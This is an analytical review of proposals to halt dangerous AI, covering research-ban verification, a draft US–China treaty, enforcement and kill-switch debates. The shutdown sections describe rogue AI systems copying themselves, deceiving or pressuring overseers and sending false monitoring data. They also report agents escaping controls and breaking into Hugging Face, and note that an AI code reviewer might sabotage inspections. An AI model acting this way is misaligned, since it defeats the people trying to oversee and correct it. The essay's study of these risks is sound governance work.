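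Preventing the spread of models is urgent because release is hard to reverse. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can refuse a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, run it on their own machines and retrain it to remove safeguards. No authority knows where all the copies are, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Tying models to particular hardware or making them resist retraining would reduce the danger from future leaks, but neither technique works well enough yet, and neither could be applied to copies already in circulation.

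Limits on open release also don't prevent theft. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Algorithms are even harder to protect than weights, because the secret is often small enough for an employee to remember. Barnett and colleagues point out that the surest way to keep a dangerous model from spreading is to prevent anyone from training it.

### Checking a ban on research

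In June 2026 the team returned to the hardest of these three purposes. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could tell whether others were obeying a ban, and leaves open which research they would ban. The paper considers three kinds of violator:

- A secret state project, with good security and perhaps hidden data centres, like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.
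- An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly capable but known to the authorities and generally law-abiding.
- Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who would probably progress slowly unless they found a new paradigm.

Scher then describes 28 mechanisms, grouped by target. Some prevent violations rather than detect them, but they still give other countries more confidence.

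| Target | Number | Examples | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | US rewards for financial whistleblowers |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Declared chips | 5 | checking training runs for new methods, screening what people ask models to do | cloud companies' detection of unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |
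| Proliferation | 3 | preventing the creation and spread of AI that can do AI research | secrecy rules for nuclear weapon designs |

The precedents vary in strength. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to informants and their families. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

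AI research is also harder to detect than a weapons programme. Only its data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint, and Scher draws on Barnett's study to argue that clusters of about eight H100s are "effectively undetectable". An inspector at a research company would also struggle to decide whether a piece of code counts as forbidden research. Until governments define forbidden research, it is hard to judge how well any of the 28 mechanisms would work.

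Scher's best answer to the problem of small clusters is to watch for attempts to use the research done on them. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect. If they tried to use a registered cluster, inspectors could check the training code for methods that did not exist before the ban. A state with a large secret data centre could still do both the research and the training there, and Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

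A ban would also deter people who might never be caught. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and most people and companies obey the law, especially when prison is a possible penalty and investors have withdrawn. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level, but describes this estimate as speculative. If a tenth of the effort meant a tenth of the speed, the 60-fold case in the earlier example would take about 11 years instead of just over one, though there is no particular reason to expect speed to fall in proportion to effort.

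### When AI does the research

All of this becomes harder if AI systems can do the research themselves. At present a secret project needs both chips and experts, and experts are scarce and may reveal the project. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Such a model is easy to copy and hard to find, particularly if it is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

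Governments could try to keep such models from being built. One possible rule would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Scher acknowledges that no test can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Another option is to restrict registered chips to running approved models. The closest precedent, the technology publishers use to prevent copying of films and music, has a poor record.

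The July 2025 paper gives a high grade to putting a ban on AI research into a model's specification, the document that sets out how its developer wants it to behave. The rule is easy to write but harder to make the model follow, because users can disguise their requests and people who have the weights can retrain the model. Screening requests on registered chips has similar weaknesses, and because running a model takes few chips, screening would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all chips.

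Enforcement would be easier in one respect if AI systems did the research, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. Scher also ranks AI review of code first among the tools for declared organisations. An automated reviewer could report a violation without showing inspectors the rest of a company's code. But inspectors would need proof that the review had taken place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. The reviewer might also be trying to sabotage the process.

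### The cost to privacy and science

Several of these measures would be extraordinary in a free society. High-risk researchers might have to use monitored computers, work in secure rooms without their phones and submit their results to a censor before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do damage by making bad rules. The paper suggests some safeguards, such as automated checks that involve a human only when they find something, and search warrants issued by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Whistleblower channels are the least intrusive measure, and Scher counts them among the most useful.

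Algorithmic progress partly supports Barnett and colleagues' reply that acting later would require more intrusive measures. As long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre, governments can leave ordinary computers alone. If the computing power needed falls far enough, they would have to monitor ordinary computers or give up trying to prevent dangerous AI. The reply is more convincing for chip controls and limits on open release than for research restrictions, which would immediately place a heavy burden on thousands of people. It also depends on early restrictions working well enough to make the later ones unnecessary.

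### Acting at the last minute

Barnett and colleagues' Last-minute Wake-up plan is for leaders who act only after serious harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then monitor compute globally and strictly limit training. As in the draft agreement, they might have to switch off chips whose use they could not verify. They would also ban some research on algorithms and try to stop the most capable models from spreading. The authors hope to exempt consumer computers, but not if dangerous models have already spread or need very little compute.

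The plan depends on a disaster bad enough to change minds but mild enough that governments can still act. It is uncertain whether such a disaster would lead to an effective response, and in August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a framework for predicting whether it would.

An appendix to the July 2025 paper covers how to respond to an emergency such as a rogue AI system or a large cyberattack. Authorities would have to find the machines running the AI system, for example through its internet address. They could slow its spread by requiring cloud providers, banks and online job platforms to check that their customers are real people. If the system was confined to data centres, shutting it down would be "relatively technically straightforward", because the buildings would be limited in number and have operators who could switch off the machines.

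A system that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop. Authorities might not find every copy, and any copy they missed could spread again. Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether a shutdown would be technically feasible. They suggest studying last resorts such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, either of which would do great harm to the public.

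### Whether the authorities could pull the plug

The easier case is less easy than it sounds. In October 2026 Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, found that American federal and state officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power at short notice. The study describes six possible responses, from the most precise to the crudest:

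| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | developer or company using the model | the system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | developer, cloud provider | it has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | developer | copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the facility | data-centre operator | the operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control |
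| Force network companies to disconnect it | internet and data-centre companies | many companies must act, and the legal powers are weak or untested |
| Cut the grid connection | utility, grid operator, government | backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

These failures may not be independent. A capable system could deceive or pressure the people who would order a shutdown, or send them false monitoring data so that nothing seemed wrong.

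If companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic way to force a shutdown, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Courts take time, and Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that a rogue system might copy itself elsewhere before an order took effect.

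The study concerns a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators can identify. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The study also covers only American authorities and the facilities where models are in use, so it does not show that a negotiated halt would fail for the same reasons. But the first emergency could well involve a moderately dangerous system, and then the Last-minute Wake-up would begin with officials seeking a judge's approval. Clear emergency powers over data-centre operators would probably help more than powers over the grid, because an operator can switch off the machines whatever their source of electricity.

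Developers are working on faster responses of their own. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to the German broadcaster DW, a proposed American kill-switch law would require a developer to disable or throttle its own rogue model. Neither measure would reach copies on machines outside the developer's control.

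Colgan and colleagues add that some AI agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If a system can do that faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. Authorities would then have to limit the damage. Barnett and colleagues recommend preparing for this by installing fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains.

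## Enforcement, objections and the political response

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues listed what governments could do to halt dangerous AI work, but did not specify which governments would act or who would decide. Four months later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI addressed both questions in a draft agreement. They worked the listed measures into fifteen articles of treaty text and added commentary and precedents, mostly from arms control. They describe the text as an illustration and expect that governments would in practice spread its contents over several treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has almost the same opening article and appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

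### Who would decide

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could later admit other powers. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip registers, write the technical rules and review training runs. In an emergency, its director-general could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

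Other countries would take on the same duties without a vote on the council. Scher and colleagues defend this because it reflects where power over AI lies and keeps the agreement easy to change. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The team suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

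The two powers would each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services, so they would not have to rely on the technical body's judgement. The body would have to pass everything it learned to both powers. Any member with credible information could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

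However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The same rule appears to cover a formal finding that one of them has broken the agreement. The inspection system is therefore weaker against the two countries most able to build superintelligence than against countries without a seat on the council.

### From sanctions to air strikes

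A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also mentions visa bans, restrictions on assets and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

If these fail, or if there is no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware. The member would need credible evidence, and would have to keep the action proportionate and state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It would not need permission, because the council reviews such actions only after they have begun. Other members promise not to retaliate against a justified action or treat it as aggression.

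The last safeguard between Washington and Beijing is what each is prepared to do alone. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so the cases are poor evidence that anyone would bomb a data centre in China or the United States. A country outside the agreement would also not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

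### Why not rely on sabotage alone

MAIM, the deterrence plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, would use similar threats without a treaty. In *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 MIRI essay that gives a personal view, Abecassis tests the plan against the usual conditions for deterrence. The deterring state needs a clear red line that it can monitor and that its rival must cross to reach the forbidden goal. The rival must also believe the threat and expect to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line.

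Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no time to react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps without clearly crossing the line. Hendrycks and co-authors want to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state can't make a credible threat unless it can already detect violations, which is what the inspections are meant to let it do.

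Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can return to a saved version of a damaged model, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. Abecassis has seen sabotage slow both sides but stop neither in tabletop exercises, but admits that the sample is small. If sabotage only delays projects, a state would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of war. Wildeford is also sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

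Abecassis recommends earlier red lines that are easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. The November draft sets red lines of this kind. Its registers would also show each side where the other's data centres are, which would make a strike more effective. Abecassis's argument about red lines therefore supports the draft over MAIM. Abecassis's doubts about whether states would be willing to strike apply to both, because the draft relies on the same weapons as a last resort.

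### Cheating in secret

A member could sign the agreement and then build superintelligence in a hidden facility. MIRI's team relies on chip tracking, auditors and informants to catch such a project, and on the prospect of punishment to deter it.

A member of the team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape monitoring. At the speeds the draft assumes, 10,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations, the scale of the leading model in the earlier example, in about 117 days. Even 10,000 would therefore be dangerous if one government held them all and could use them together. More likely, the missing chips would be scattered among many owners and would gradually wear out, and a single cluster of 10,000 would be hard to hide from intelligence services.

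The reply works for companies and most governments. There is a good chance, but no assurance, of detecting a great power that hid chips before signing, and the veto on inspections lowers that chance. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, but they are more hopeful about rules for data centres, which are the target here.

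### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues accept the premise of this objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The team's answer to countries that stay outside the agreement is for members to stop selling them AI chips and chipmaking machines. Countries that joined could use supervised chips for permitted purposes. The United States and China could also apply a lot of pressure, because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with one or the other. Cutting off hardware is the team's strongest reply, because an outsider would have to recreate one of the most complicated supply chains in the world.

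Enforcement against countries outside the proposed agreement becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because members could respond to an outsider's research only with more pressure or force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also say the agreement could not tolerate even one such failure.

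The plan also assumes that the two leading powers go first. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, which eva b posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes instead that middle powers form a coalition and press the superpowers to join. The coalition would apply this pressure through export controls on AI hardware and software and restrictions on importing AI services from non-members. It would rely on a verification system such as the one in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. Other countries could then act even while Washington and Beijing refuse to. Their leverage is uneven, though, because most middle powers have little that a superpower needs for AI. The Netherlands is an exception, since it makes machines that nobody can easily replace.

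### Rivals who do not trust each other

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), a post by Abecassis, compares the agreement to a wartime alliance. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Churchill joined forces with Stalin, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Abecassis argues that if superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, the United States and China have the same reason to cooperate. In Abecassis's view, the two governments would not need to be equally worried. One could be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other had enough doubt to hesitate.

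The examples show that enemies can cooperate without trust once they recognise a common danger, but not how governments come to recognise one before its worst effects occur. Abecassis concedes that the threat from AI is less clear and less external than an invading army. The cases also differ because wartime allies kept their weapons and used them against the enemy, whereas a halt would require each side to give up a technology that might let it dominate the other.

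*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why better inspection technology may not settle the matter. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

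The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year is the same kind of number. Daley argues that the problem could get worse with AI. Better analysis helps inspectors catch violations, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same data, and domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand more access. Cankaya's sealed-room design would reduce the secrets an inspector could learn, but governments would still have to agree on how much doubt to tolerate.

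Daley's example is a more modest bargain in which the two powers warn each other of large training runs but keep developing AI. Even this bargain makes sense only if neither power expects a small lead to become permanent. Daley writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

MIRI's team would answer that nobody wins a race to a machine that kills both sides. That reply is a prediction about how leaders would behave if they came to believe this. The objection is right about the present, since in 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They sketch a gradual route in which the two governments would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then exchange confidential reports and announce large training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. The early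 steps resemble Daley's bargain and would be useful even if the later ones never came.

### Abuse of power

An agreement that tracks researchers, gathers chips in a few places and authorises air strikes gives governments a lot of power they could misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states as safeguards.

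One weakness of the comparison is that it assumes a superintelligence that does what its owners want, which MIRI thinks developers are not on track to build. If the superintelligence would obey nobody, the danger is extinction, and the argument about tyranny adds little. The argument is more useful for persuading people who are optimistic about alignment, since they have the most reason to fear whoever controls the superintelligence.

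Control by several states would also be limited at first, because the council would have only two members, the United States and China. Amendments would take effect when both agreed, and other countries could only make recommendations. If a smaller country complained that a member had misused Protective Actions, the council would judge the complaint. Mutual suspicion might keep the two members from abusing their powers against each other, but it would do less to protect third countries, or citizens whose own government used the rules as a pretext. A larger council would help, but it would decide more slowly than the team wants.

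### A halt that never ends

The draft sets no end date for the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting them but leave the details open: an alignment research field that has solved problems reliably for years, established agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

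A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but this would not free it to resume the AI race. It would first have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors disable them, and it could still be a target of Protective Actions after leaving.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) of ETH Zürich considers how such an agreement should end. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified what achievements would end it. Most concentrate on how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke compares possible conditions for lifting AI limits by how accurately they track the danger, whether the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better than a date, which is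 easy to verify but is not tied to safety, though such progress is harder to judge. Finke proposes starting with a date and using the time to work out the conditions.

| | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | unlimited | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 |
| Conditions for lifting limits | suggestions, with details left open | a new organisation proposes them and the parties must agree |
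| Notice for withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |

The four-month figure is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far. Finke assumes that a country outside the agreement might suddenly build one, and wants members to have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would drop the right to withdraw.

Finke's plan addresses the fear of a permanent halt better than MIRI's does, and governments would probably find it easier to sign. But if the parties cannot agree on conditions or on an extension, the limits expire whether or not anyone has solved alignment, so a government that wants to race needs only to obstruct the talks. Finke also points out that developers could spend the last years of the term preparing for the limits to expire. A fixed term with repeated extensions might be a reasonable compromise, though MIRI would have to accept that each renewal could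 fail.

### Who has taken up the proposals

The clearest uses of the team's work draw on the November draft rather than the July list of tools. Finke's paper, presented at an ICML workshop on technical AI governance in Seoul in 2026, assumes a limit on training compute like the draft's. Scher and Soares commented on the paper beforehand, so it is not entirely independent of the team. The middle-powers proposal builds on the draft's verification articles. Both come from researchers and advocates, and neither is evidence that a government has adopted the plan.

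In November 2025, MIRI's Abecassis welcomed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the American senators Hawley and Blumenthal, as "an exciting step". The comment does not show that MIRI influenced the bill.

### Kill switches and pauses in 2026

The idea of stopping dangerous AI spread much further in 2026. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll taken after a series of incidents that summer in which AI systems had gone "rogue". Six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half said development should pause. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The incidents are a more obvious explanation for the public mood than any policy paper.

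Other lawmakers want a narrower power. Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act on the stated grounds that AI systems can go rogue and resist human intervention. Bambauer and Nguyen, writing in the Washington Examiner, attack the bill as policy inspired by science fiction (*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026). Klaassen and Frazier find it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts are asking similar questions.

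These doubts apply only partly to MIRI's plan. A kill switch is for a system already misbehaving, while the draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building such a system. The draft also specifies more clearly what is forbidden and who decides, at least until a member acts alone under the article on Protective Actions.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The headline refers to superintelligences "created in the US", which is the familiar worry about countries that do not stop. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch alone, and MIRI's team makes the same point about countries that pause alone, but it is much weaker against an agreement that includes the United States.

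According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace of AI development, but they were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. Klaassen and Frazier note that Anthropic warned in its stock-market listing filing in September that AI may pose existential risks to humanity. A company can hold these views and still keep building because it expects its competitors to continue. Better verification would remove one reason for that expectation, but the United States and China would still have to want an agreement.
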